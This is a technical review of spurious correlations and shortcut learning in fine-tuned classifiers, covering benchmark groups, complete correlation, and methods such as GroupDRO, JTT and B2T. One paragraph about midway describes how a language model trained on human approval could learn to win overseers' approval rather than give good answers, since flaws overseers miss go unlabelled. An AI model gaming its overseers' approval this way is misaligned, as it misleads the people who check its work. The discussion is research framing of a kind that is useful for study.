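# Finding spurious correlations in fine-tuned models when the data contain no counterexamples

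## Shortcuts, groups and missing counterexamples

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link in a dataset between a label and a feature that does not define the label. For instance, photographs of waterbirds usually show water, but water does not make a bird a waterbird. A model trained on such photographs may learn to use the water in its predictions, and the correlation is then called a shortcut. People normally discover shortcuts when the model makes a mistake, such as classifying a duck in a wood as a landbird. Examples like this, in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label, are called counterexamples. If a dataset contains none, a model with the shortcut and a model without it can score equally well on all the available examples. Finding the shortcut then requires other methods, many of which examine the model's weights or internal representations.

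### Fine-tuning, embeddings and linear probes

Our running example is a pretrained image model that is fine-tuned to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Pretraining on a large, general collection of images has already taught the model to represent shapes, textures and scenes. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset made for one purpose, here bird photographs labelled "waterbird" or "landbird". The usual procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM, or standard training), adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over the training examples. The loss on an example is higher when the model gives less probability to the right label. This objective doesn't distinguish the bird from its background, so the model can lower the loss by relying on a patch of lake as well as on a webbed foot.

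The network turns each image into an embedding, a long vector of numbers $z$. The last layer holds one weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$ and computes the score $w_k \cdot z$, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. Full fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network. A linear probe takes less compute to train, because the pretrained part stays frozen and only a last layer is trained on its embeddings. A probe can also learn shortcuts. If some direction in the embedding correlates with water in the image, training can put weight on that direction. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) mostly studies shortcuts with linear probes, because one weight vector per class is far easier to inspect than a whole network. It relies on earlier work by Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that core and spurious features tend to be linearly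 separable in a network's final representation.

### Core features, spurious features and groups

A core feature defines the label, and the model is meant to use it. In the bird task, the core features are those of the bird itself, such as its bill, feet and plumage, and the background is spurious. Statistics alone cannot distinguish core features from spurious ones. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) points out that an unintended signal is a problem because the model was not meant to use it, however well it predicts the label. A background that matched the bird in every photograph would still be spurious.

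Researchers study the problem by dividing a dataset into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. It has four groups because it combines two kinds of bird with two kinds of background. They cut birds out of photographs from an existing collection and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). They labelled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land.

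That leaves 4,795 training images: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The last two groups, 240 images in all, are the counterexamples. The counts come from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), but its appendix swaps the group names. The 95% rule and Sagawa and colleagues' figure for the smallest group show which count belongs to which group.

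A rule that used only the background would classify the other 4,555 images correctly, giving it an average accuracy of 95%. Its worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any single group, would be zero. The two measures differ this much because the average weights each group by its size, so a group of 56 images out of 4,795 can change it by at most 1.2 percentage points.

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet50, a common image network, on this set with standard training. The model classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On test images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group. The counterexamples in the training data therefore did not prevent the shortcut, which was exposed only because the test data also contained counterexamples.

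### A correlation in the data and a shortcut in the model

Păduraru and colleagues distinguish spurious correlations in a dataset from those a classifier has learned. A dataset has a spurious correlation when the presence of some class-independent concept greatly affects how the labels are distributed. A classifier has learned one when the presence of a concept causally unrelated to the class significantly changes the probabilities the classifier assigns. Anyone can check for the first kind by counting examples, without a model, but the second depends on how a particular model behaves.

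A dataset can contain a correlation without the model learning to use it as a shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues trained several models on the same Waterbirds images. After one pass through the data, standard training gave 93.8% average accuracy and 6.7% worst-group accuracy, while GroupDRO, which uses group labels to give more weight to the groups with the highest loss, gave 93.2% and 86.0%. Some of the difference may have nothing to do with backgrounds, since waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images and a barely trained model may favour "landbird" for that reason alone. Even so, the dataset alone clearly does not determine how much a model depends on the background. Păduraru and colleagues add that some correlations may be harder to learn than the class itself, in which case the model may not learn them at all.

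A model can also have a shortcut when its fine-tuning data don't contain the correlation, because it may have learned the shortcut in pretraining. CLIP, an OpenAI model that embeds images and texts in the same space, can classify images without task-specific training by comparing each image with phrases such as "a photo of a waterbird" and picking the closest. Păduraru and colleagues tested CLIP on Waterbirds without fine-tuning it on any Waterbirds images, and measured 84.2% average accuracy and 35.2% on the worst group. The background may not be the cause, since "landbird" is an unusual word that CLIP may simply handle badly, but the result does mean that poor worst-group accuracy after fine-tuning is not always caused by the fine-tuning data. Păduraru and colleagues believe that most of the shortcuts they find come from the fine-tuning data, but concede that formally separating the two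 origins remains an open problem.

### CelebA and CivilComments

Two benchmarks besides Waterbirds recur in this literature. One is CelebA, which contains over 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 annotated attributes. Sagawa and colleagues made hair colour (blond or dark) the label and gender the spurious feature. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, the smallest of the four groups. The correlation seems to work mainly in one direction. Păduraru and colleagues report that feminine features did not push their classifier towards either hair colour, whereas "man" was among the concepts tied to non-blond hair.

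The text dataset CivilComments comes from the comment-hosting platform Civil Comments, which released 1.8 million comments when it closed in 2017 (*A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, 2023). About ten annotators, sometimes many more, rated each comment for toxicity, and a subset of 450,000 also has tags for the identities a comment mentions, such as gender or religion. Annotators marked comments as toxic at different rates depending on the identity mentioned, so a model can use the mention of an identity as a cue for the label. The usual test, described in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021), crosses eight identities with the two labels to make 16 groups, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities.

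| Benchmark | Label | Spurious feature | Groups | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | blond or dark hair | gender | 4 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| CivilComments | toxic or not | mention of an identity | 16, overlapping | 92.2% | 56.0% |

All the accuracies are for standard training. The figures for the two image sets come from Sagawa and colleagues, and those for CivilComments come from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets whose training and test data differ in realistic ways. The models are old, but the benchmarks are still used. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels, and CelebA. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity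 Sets* (2026) reports it on CivilComments.

### Deleting the minority groups

Worst-group accuracy can reveal shortcuts on all three benchmarks only because they contain counterexamples. Researchers study the harder case by removing the counterexamples. Lee and colleagues kept only the majority groups of the Waterbirds training set, landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, so the background predicts the label perfectly. They call this complete correlation. The rules "it is a waterbird if it looks like one" and "it is a waterbird if there is water" then fit the training data equally well, and testing on held-out images drawn in the same way cannot distinguish them either.

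The test images keep all four groups, so researchers can see afterwards which rule the model learned, which someone with a naturally incomplete dataset cannot do. Standard training on the reduced Waterbirds set gave Lee and colleagues a worst-group accuracy of 7.0%, where random guessing would give 50%. Păduraru and colleagues made the same kind of deletion but used linear probes on CLIP embeddings, and got 43.2%. The two set-ups used different pretrained models and also differed in how much of the model training could change, so it is hard to say which difference led to the higher accuracy.

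Results from such reduced datasets need care when compared across papers. Making hair colour and gender completely correlated in CelebA requires deleting the dark-haired women as well as the blond men. Lee and colleagues' reduced versions of CelebA use other pairs of attributes, such as a slightly open mouth as the label and lipstick as the spurious feature, so their CelebA figures do not apply to the blond-hair task. In CivilComments the groups overlap, so removing a comment from one identity's group may also remove it from another's.

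### How counterexamples go missing in practice

Counterexamples can be scarce even when the data contain some. Sagawa and colleagues deliberately balanced the backgrounds in their validation and test sets, which they could do only because they pasted the birds onto the backgrounds themselves. They note that a validation set is typically a random sample of the available data, with the same skew. Waterbirds has 1,199 validation images, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023). If that set had the same skew as the training data, it would contain about 14 waterbirds on land. With a somewhat smaller dataset or a somewhat stronger correlation, the expected number soon falls below one.

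The way a dataset is collected can rule out counterexamples. Marks and colleagues, citing a 2018 paper by Zech and colleagues, mention tasks in which the examples of different classes come from different sources. Suppose that one hospital supplies all the scans of sick patients and another supplies all the scans of healthy ones. Anything that distinguishes the two hospitals' scans, such as the image contrast or a marker in the corner, then predicts the diagnosis perfectly. Collecting more scans in the same way does not help, because a counterexample would have to show a healthy patient from the first hospital or a sick one from the second.

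In other cases the missing combination exists in the world, but nobody has recorded it. Lee and colleagues use the example of a dataset with cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that recognises the animal and one that recognises the ground would both be perfectly accurate on this dataset. A single labelled photograph of a cow in the desert would distinguish them, but people usually photograph cows where cows live. Lee and colleagues also examine a medical case that comes close to this. In a large set of chest X-rays, many images of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A standard classifier separated sick from healthy patients well when the sick had drains (an AUC of 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) and much less well when they did not (0.717). The patients without drains are the ones who still need the diagnosis. The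 gap was measurable because the dataset included some of these patients, and a hospital that kept only the scans taken after treatment could not have detected it.

Nobody in this literature has really counted how often counterexamples are completely absent. Păduraru and colleagues write that, outside the standard benchmarks, held-out data rarely contain the counterexamples that error analysis needs. This is a general observation, but their example makes it plausible. In ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, firefighters often appear with fire trucks, and each class has only about 50 validation images. Those images would include firefighters beside something else only by luck.

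When a language model is trained on human approval, collecting more examples is not enough to supply counterexamples. Overseers rate the model's answers, and the ratings serve as training labels. The developers want desirable answers, but the labels record only which answers were approved. Marks and colleagues raise this case, crediting the concern to Ngo and colleagues and to Casper and colleagues. If the training tasks are easy enough for the overseers to judge correctly, "approved by the overseer" and "desirable" coincide on every labelled example, and a model could learn either. On harder tasks, a bad answer can win approval because the overseer does not notice what is wrong with it. A counterexample would be such an answer correctly labelled as bad, and producing that label takes someone who can see what the overseer misses. Marks and colleagues mention this case as a reason to study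 complete correlation but did not test it directly. Their experiment used a simpler stand-in, a set of short professional biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman.

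## Why accuracy and worst-group error show nothing

When a dataset has no counterexamples, no score computed from it can reliably distinguish a model that recognises birds from one that recognises backgrounds. Training methods that normally reduce errors on small groups fail for the same reason.

### Two rules with the same score

Suppose a dataset contains 500 waterbirds on water and 500 landbirds on land. One model follows the bird rule and predicts "waterbird" when the bird looks like one. Another follows the background rule and predicts "waterbird" when the picture contains water. The table compares the two models on this incomplete set and on a balanced set of 1,000 images.

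| Group | Images, incomplete set | Images, balanced set | Bird rule | Background rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 500 | 250 | 100% | 100% |
| Landbirds on land | 500 | 250 | 100% | 100% |
| Waterbirds on land | 0 | 250 | 100% | 0% |
| Landbirds on water | 0 | 250 | 100% | 0% |

On the incomplete set, both rules score 100% overall and 100% in each group that has any images. Accuracy is undefined for an empty group, so worst-group accuracy covers only the observed groups and is also 100%. Precision, recall and the confusion matrix can't distinguish the rules either, because they depend only on the labels and predictions, which are the same for both rules. On the balanced set, the bird rule still scores 100%, while the background rule falls to 50% on average and 0% in its worst group.

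In practice, held-out accuracy may even favour the wrong model, because lakes are probably easier to recognise than bills and feet. If the bird model misclassified 30 of the 1,000 images in the incomplete set, it would score 97%, and anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would pick the background model. Lee and colleagues built a small artificial case of this kind by adding noise to the correct feature, so that the correct rule made some errors and the unintended rule made none.

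### The set of near-optimal functions

Lee and colleagues state the general argument in terms of risk, which is the average loss of a function over a whole distribution of examples. Let $p$ be the distribution the data come from, $\mathcal{F}$ the set of functions the model could learn, and $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ the risk of a function $f$. The $\varepsilon$-optimal set contains every function whose risk is at most some small number $\varepsilon$:

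$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} \mid \mathcal{L}_p(f) \le \varepsilon \}$$

Any two functions in this set give nearly the same predictions on examples from $p$. If the loss counts errors, two classifiers can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens on at most $2\varepsilon$ of the distribution, or 2% of images when $\varepsilon$ is 1%. Cross-entropy loss gives a similar bound. In a two-class task, a wrong answer has a loss of at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so a classifier with risk $\varepsilon$ is wrong on at most about $1.44\varepsilon$ of the examples.

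The training, validation and test sets normally all come from $p$. Cross-validation only divides the same examples differently. A larger test set estimates each model's risk more precisely, but if both risks are below $\varepsilon$, this does not reveal which model uses the background. Regularisation tuned on held-out examples from $p$ has the same limitation.

Groups missing from the training data do not affect the risk. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* writes the training distribution as a mixture of groups, $P = \sum_g \alpha_g P_g$, where $\alpha_g$ is the share of group $g$. The risk is then the weighted sum of the risks within the groups, $\sum_g \alpha_g \mathcal{L}_g(f)$. If waterbirds on land have a share of zero, the model's loss on them is multiplied by zero, so the overall risk is the same whether the model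 gets all of them right or all of them wrong.

The set usually contains far more than two functions. In a toy task from Lee and colleagues, each example is a point in the plane. The training points of one class all lie in the upper left quarter, and those of the other class all lie in the lower right, so a vertical, horizontal or diagonal line can separate the classes perfectly. The test points fill all four quarters, and their labels depend only on left and right. The vertical line classifies all of them correctly, the horizontal line half, and the diagonal three quarters. A bird classifier could likewise rely on both the bird and the background, and we couldn't tell from a perfect score on the incomplete set how much it relied on each.

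Lee and colleagues conclude that the source data alone give insufficient reason to prefer any member of the set. Choosing the simplest rule that fits, as people often do in science, helps only when the intended rule is the simpler one. A rule that checks for water may well be simpler than one that covers every species of duck and gull.

### When a few counterexamples exist

Most real datasets probably contain some counterexamples, but a validation set may include none of them. If counterexamples make up a share $p$ of the data and the validation set has $n$ independently drawn examples, the chance that it includes none is $(1-p)^n$. If 1% of the photographs in an ImageNet class are counterexamples, the chance that its 50 validation images include none is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%.

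| Share of counterexamples | Chance that 50 examples contain none | Examples needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 59 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because the formula assumes independent draws, and counterexamples may come in clusters. For instance, if one photographer took all the pictures of ducks in a wood, a sample without that photographer's work contains none of them.

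One counterexample is rarely enough to reveal a spurious correlation. A single error in 50 images lowers a class's accuracy by two percentage points and looks like any other mistake. Measuring worst-group accuracy requires more examples and knowing which feature to group them by. A naturally skewed Waterbirds validation set has only about 14 waterbirds on land, so if the true accuracy on them were 60%, the estimate would have a standard error of about 13 points.

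### Why reweighting has nothing to reweight

GroupDRO looks better suited to the problem, since it trains on the worst group's loss instead of the average. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, write its objective as

$$\min_f \max_{q} \sum_{g} q_g \, \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $q$ is a set of group weights that sum to one. The inner maximisation moves weight to the groups with the highest loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the model to lower that loss. In ordinary Waterbirds, a model that relies on the background has a high loss on the 56 waterbirds on land, so those images gain weight. Without those images, the algorithm has no loss to compute for that group. Only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land remain, and the background rule has zero loss on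 both. Simpler methods that multiply the weight of rare examples also fail, because there are no such examples to reweight.

When the correlation is complete, the two remaining groups are the two classes, so GroupDRO can only shift weight between waterbirds and landbirds. This can correct class imbalance, but it doesn't favor a model that uses the bird over one that uses the background.

A nearly complete correlation is enough to cause problems. Park and colleagues trained models on ColorMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits whose colour correlates with the label, and gradually strengthened the correlation. They also tested a version missing one of the four groups. The table gives worst-group accuracies, including those of ReSample, which rebalances the data by sampling.

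| Method | 80% correlation | 90% | 95% | 99% | One group missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 30.9% | 7.8% | 10.1% | 8.5% | 9.7% |
| GroupDRO | 73.1% | 72.7% | 70.7% | 38.7% | 44.1% |
| ReSample | 72.2% | 70.8% | 70.7% | 45.4% | 16.3% |

GroupDRO's performance drops little up to 95% and then collapses. Two other works offer an explanation that fits this pattern. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) suggests that a very small minority group may not represent the variety of its kind, which would limit how well any model trained on it can generalise. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) makes the same objection to upweighting, which gives the existing minority examples more weight but adds no new ones.

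Park and colleagues' own method did best with one group missing, at 59.6%. It penalises a classifier for relying on the direction in the embedding that separates differently coloured examples of the same class. This works because one class still appears in both colours when a group is missing. Under complete correlation, each class comes in only one colour, so the method would have no such direction to penalise.

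### Results with the minority groups removed

Lee et al. and Păduraru et al. both ran standard training and GroupDRO on their reduced benchmarks. Lee et al. also ran JTT ("Just Train Twice"), which upweights the training examples that a first model gets wrong. One of their datasets is MultiNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is negation words such as "never", which are common in contradictions.

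| Benchmark, minority groups removed | Standard training | JTT | GroupDRO | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (Lee) | 7.0% | 26.5% | 47.1% | 50% |
| MultiNLI (Lee) | 22.8% | 40.5% | 39.8% | 33.3% |
| Waterbirds (Păduraru) | 43.2% | – | 38.9% | 50% |
| CelebA, hair colour (Păduraru) | 9.6% | – | 8.1% | 50% |
| CivilComments (Păduraru) | 18.6% | – | 18.7% | 50% |

In Păduraru and colleagues' experiments, GroupDRO never clearly beat standard training on worst-group accuracy. The gap of about four points on Waterbirds was smaller than the reported spread of either result. Their standard training already balanced the classes, and GroupDRO can do little more than that when each class has only one group. Penalizing the spurious concepts found by their own method did better on Waterbirds, with a worst-group accuracy of 57.9%.

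In Lee and colleagues' Waterbirds experiments, GroupDRO reached 47.1% worst-group accuracy, against 7.0% for standard training, even though it had no counterexamples to upweight. Its average accuracy was lower, at 55.6% against 60.5%. A model that scores about 50% in every group has stopped relying on the background but hasn't learned much about birds. Class balance may explain part of the change, since the reduced training set has more than three landbirds for every waterbird. The GroupDRO result also had a reported spread of 8.9 points between runs.

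MultiNLI is a partial exception. JTT and GroupDRO both beat random guessing on it and raised average accuracy from 53.2% to about 80%. This is probably because negation helps identify only one of the three classes. A model still has to compare the two sentences to tell "follows" from "neither", and what it learns may carry over to the missing groups.

Complete correlation does not always produce a strong shortcut. In Lee and colleagues' reduced versions of CelebA, standard training reached 71.9% accuracy on the worst group, well above chance, when the label was wavy hair and the spurious feature was high cheekbones. It reached only 23.0% when the label was heavy make-up and the spurious feature was big lips. Someone with only the reduced data would have had no counterexamples to reveal this difference.

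Lee and colleagues' cleanest test uses images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. In the training data, a zero always appears with a car and a one always appears with a truck. In the test data, either digit can appear with either vehicle, and the label depends on the vehicle. Standard training, JTT and GroupDRO all scored no better than 50%, the accuracy of a model that uses only the digit. When Lee and colleagues mixed enough uncorrelated examples into the training set, these methods became about as accurate as the team's own approach, which trains several classifiers to disagree on unlabelled data.

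### Which rule training finds

The data fit both rules, but training still has to produce some function. In the digit-and-vehicle test, the model apparently learned the simpler rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that this happens in a small artificial setting.

Each example is a list of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. The correct label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two numbers, $-x_1x_2$, which is $+1$ when they differ and $-1$ when they match. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ predicts the label by itself, so a model has to combine them. The third number, $x_3$, is the spurious feature. It equals the label in a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the examples and has the opposite sign in the remaining fraction $\lambda$, which are the counterexamples. The other numbers are noise.

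LaBonte and Muthukumar train a network with two layers by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a fresh batch of examples. Their theorem covers what they call maximal correlation. The share of counterexamples need not be exactly zero, but it must be far below $1/\log d$ and so shrink towards zero as $d$ grows. The theorem also requires small initial weights, a small learning rate, a sufficiently wide network and large batches. Under these conditions, after a number of steps that would be enough to learn XOR if $x_3$ were absent, the following holds with high probability for some large constant $C$:

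$$\text{accuracy where } x_3 \text{ matches the label} \ge 1 - d^{-C}, \qquad \text{accuracy where it does not} \le d^{-C}$$

As $d$ grows, the first accuracy approaches 100% and the second approaches 0%. The network therefore behaves like the background rule, even though it could represent XOR and has seen enough data to learn it.

The proof tracks the weights during training. Because $x_3$ predicts the label by itself, the weights on it start growing almost immediately. The weights for XOR also grow, but their initial gradient is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. Soon the network classifies most examples correctly and with confidence. The logistic loss is nearly flat for confident correct answers, so those examples hardly change the weights any more. The counterexamples still have a high loss, but they are too rare to make the XOR weights large.

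When the share of counterexamples stays fixed as $d$ grows, the outcome may be different. LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence here, from simulations and a simplified calculation with one neuron. In that calculation, once the spurious weight has levelled off, the XOR weight grows at the rate

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

The rate is about 0.40 when 10% of the examples are counterexamples, 0.09 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%. It approaches zero as the counterexamples disappear, so the time XOR needs to overtake the shortcut grows without limit. In the simulations with enough counterexamples, the network learned XOR but also kept the shortcut, with different neurons handling each.

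How far the theorem applies to fine-tuned models is unclear. It covers a two-layer network trained from scratch on binary data, with one correct feature and one spurious feature. A pretrained image model already represents both birds and backgrounds before fine-tuning, so the background may not have the same early advantage. The 71.9% on wavy hair also suggests that models do not always rely so completely on the shortcut. The theorem is best read as proving that ordinary training can fail completely, even with no mistake in the procedure.

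### What a model uses and what counts as spurious

Two models can make the same predictions on every available image and still differ on other images. Given a duck in a forest, for example, one might predict "waterbird" because of the bird and the other "landbird" because of the background. Two such models must differ in their weights or architecture, which determine a model's output on every possible input, whereas a test set only measures its output on the images in the set. Studying a model's internals could therefore, in principle, show without any counterexamples whether it uses the background, although this may be hard with millions of weights.

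Whether the background is spurious depends on the intended task. Suppose the developer wants to sort the photographs of 500 waterbirds on water and 500 landbirds on land by habitat. Recognising ducks is then the shortcut, because the model is meant to detect water, even though the images, the two classes and the model's weights are unchanged. Similarly, a chest drain in an X-ray is a shortcut for diagnosing a collapsed lung but a core feature for finding patients who have already had treatment.

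Păduraru and colleagues' definition of a learned spurious correlation combines the two questions. They answer the second with outside knowledge, using a language model and a dictionary of word relations to discard concepts related to the class names. This filter depends on how informative the names are. It can use the name "waterbird" to infer that a lake is not part of the class definition, but it could not do this if the class were called "category 1".

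## Why error patterns and dataset statistics fall short

Some tools for finding previously unknown shortcuts examine the model's mistakes, some use the model's behaviour to sort the training examples, and some examine only the dataset. Many of them work well when the data contain counterexamples. Without counterexamples, the model's mistakes and the sorted examples reveal little about the shortcut. The dataset can still reveal a suspicious feature, but not whether the model uses it.

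### Finding a shared feature in the mistakes

If a bird classifier gets some validation images wrong, a person can look for what those images have in common. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023) automate this search in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*. Their method, Bias-to-Text (B2T), uses a captioning model to describe each misclassified image and extracts the words that recur in the captions. If many misclassified waterbirds have captions like "a bird standing in the forest", "forest" becomes a candidate spurious feature.

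A word can also recur because it fits every image in the class. B2T therefore uses CLIP to compare the misclassified images with the correctly classified ones, and gives each keyword $a$ the score

$$s(a) = \mathrm{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \mathrm{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}})$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the average similarity between the word's embedding and the embeddings of the images in a set. The word "bird" fits both sets about equally well, so its score is near zero. If the model mostly fails on waterbirds in forests, "forest" fits the misclassified waterbirds much better and gets a high score.

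El Kayouhi, Asma and colleagues (2025) repeated the work in *Revisiting B2T* and confirmed that B2T can extract such keywords from captions, identify whether a word represents a bias, and outperform other bias-discovery methods. They rejected the claim that it also finds labelling errors. However, B2T depends heavily on the captions, and Kim and colleagues report that it fails on X-rays and satellite images, presumably because general captioning models describe such images poorly. It might therefore miss the chest drains that mark treated patients, even in a dataset that includes untreated patients.

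When the correlation is complete, a model that relies on the background may make no mistakes, which leaves $D_{\text{wrong}}$ empty and the score undefined. Any mistakes it makes may be unrelated to the background, in which case B2T will return words that describe blurred photographs or half-hidden birds. Some mistakes could still hint at the correlation. For example, a model that relies on water might fail on a waterbird in a pond so overgrown that little water shows, and B2T might then return "grass" as a keyword. But such an image is a partial counterexample, and there is no guarantee that a dataset contains enough of them.

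### Comparing accuracy with and without an object

Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, also rely on mistakes, but they start from a list of possible cues. They take a large vocabulary of object names, remove the names of the classes themselves, and run a detector that can search images for any named object. For each object $s$ in a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ they compute the accuracy gap

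$$\delta(\mathcal{D}, s) = \mathrm{acc}(\mathcal{D} \mid s = 1) - \mathrm{acc}(\mathcal{D} \mid s = 0)$$

An object's accuracy gap is the model's accuracy on images with the object minus its accuracy on images without it. A person reviews the objects with the largest gaps and decides which are spurious. This review is necessary because a feature that belongs to the class can also produce a large gap. For example, a model that misses taxis that aren't yellow puts too much weight on color, but yellow is a reasonable part of what a taxi looks like.

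The team applied this to ImageNet with a CLIP model that had not been fine-tuned for the task. CLIP's accuracy on baby pacifiers was 62.1 percentage points lower in images without a baby, and it most often confused them with water bottles. The gap was 45.2 points for can openers without a can and 18.5 points for erasers without a hand. These gaps are fairly direct evidence about the model because they compare images of the same class. They don't fully establish the cause, since pacifiers without babies might also be harder to classify for some other reason.

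Comparing groups within a class also helps to interpret a low worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, Yang, Nushi and colleagues found that the larger of two CLIP models classified only 34.0% of waterbirds on land correctly. But it classified only 55.6% correctly on water, so it had trouble with waterbirds in general, and the background explains at most the difference of about 22 points. The smaller model classified 59.0% correctly on land and 91.6% on water, so its gap was larger, at about 33 points, even though it was more accurate on land.

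ImageNet has so few validation images per class that the team searched for gaps in the training images instead. They could do this because CLIP had not been fine-tuned on those images. A fine-tuned model may classify all its training images correctly, as Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds model did, and every gap measured on the training set is then zero even if the model has a shortcut.

The pacifier experiment also suggests that an accuracy gap can close while the model still attends to the cue. The team fine-tuned CLIP on two classes, pacifiers and water bottles. Standard training raised worst-group accuracy on pacifiers from 30.8% to 96.2%, but heat maps of the image regions that influenced the prediction still centred on the babies' faces. This is weak evidence, because heat maps are a rough guide and the test set was small, but it is a reason not to treat a small accuracy gap as proof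 that the shortcut has gone.

The gap can't be computed when the correlation is complete. If every photograph of a pacifier includes a baby, $\mathrm{acc}(\mathcal{D} \mid s = 0)$ is an average over no images. Pooling the classes doesn't help. In Waterbirds without its minority groups, the pooled gap only compares accuracy on the two classes, so it is zero for any model that classifies both correctly.

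### Sorting examples when nobody has labelled the groups

GroupDRO requires group labels, which people can't supply if they don't know the spurious feature. Group-inference methods try to replace those labels with a signal from a trained model. They pick out training examples, usually to give them more weight when training a second model, but they don't identify the feature those examples share.

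*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses a model's early mistakes to find counterexamples. The method, JTT, trains a first model in the standard way with some regularisation, collects the training examples it misclassifies, and gives them more weight in training a second model. The idea is that the first model quickly learns the background rule and so misclassifies the waterbirds on land. A large network eventually fits these counterexamples too and then makes no training errors, so the first model's training has to stop before that. In practice, people choose when to stop using validation data with group labels, so the method still needs some of the information it was meant to do without.

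*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) introduced EVaLS, which removes this requirement. EVaLS ranks examples by their loss under a model from standard training, builds a balanced set of high-loss and low-loss examples, and retrains only the last layer on that set. To choose settings without group labels, it divides the validation data into inferred "environments" in which the correlation has different strengths, then keeps the settings with the best accuracy in the worst environment. A later paper on the method, *Exploiting What Trained Models Learn for Making Them Robust to Spurious Correlations*, reports competitive worst-group accuracy without any group labels.

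*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) uses a still simpler signal. Kumar trains a model until it fits the training data, blurs every training image, and flags the images whose predicted class changes. The proposed explanation is that the model classifies most images by one shared cue, such as the background, but has to memorise the exceptions one by one. Disturbing an image should change a memorised prediction more easily than one based on the shared cue.

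The results on the Waterbirds training set fit this explanation:

| Group | Images | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

The test flags counterexamples at roughly ten times the rate of other images, but counterexamples are so rare that they make up only 169 of the 462 flagged images (36.6%). Kumar then split each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrained the model, sampling all four sets equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when sampling used the true group labels.

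That is most of the possible gain for very little effort, but the evidence is limited to one dataset, one training run and one size of blur. The flips also have a simpler possible explanation. Blurring removes fine detail and keeps coarse structure and colour, so a blurred waterbird in a forest may lose its bill and feet while the forest stays recognisable. The prediction would then follow the background, whether or not memorised images are fragile in general. If so, blur may work less well when the spurious feature is a fine detail, such as a small marker in the corner of a scan.

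The flagged images could help a person guess the spurious feature. By the rates in the table, about half of the flagged waterbirds are on land, compared with 5% of all waterbirds in the training set, so someone looking through the flagged images might well notice the forests. But the person would still have to name the feature themselves, which would be harder for a feature that people don't readily see.

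Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, argue that errors and losses are unreliable signals because they mix the effect of a shortcut with label noise and ordinary difficulty. Their method, CHORD, looks at where examples lie in the embedding space. For an example with embedding $z_i$ and label $y_i$, it computes

$$d_i = \lVert z_i - \mu_{y_i} \rVert^2 - \min_{u \neq y_i} \lVert z_i - \mu_u \rVert^2$$

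where $\mu_k$ is the average embedding of class $k$. If $d_i$ is positive, the example lies closer to another class than to its own, and CHORD treats it as an outlier. A waterbird on land might be an outlier because the forest pulls its embedding towards the landbirds.

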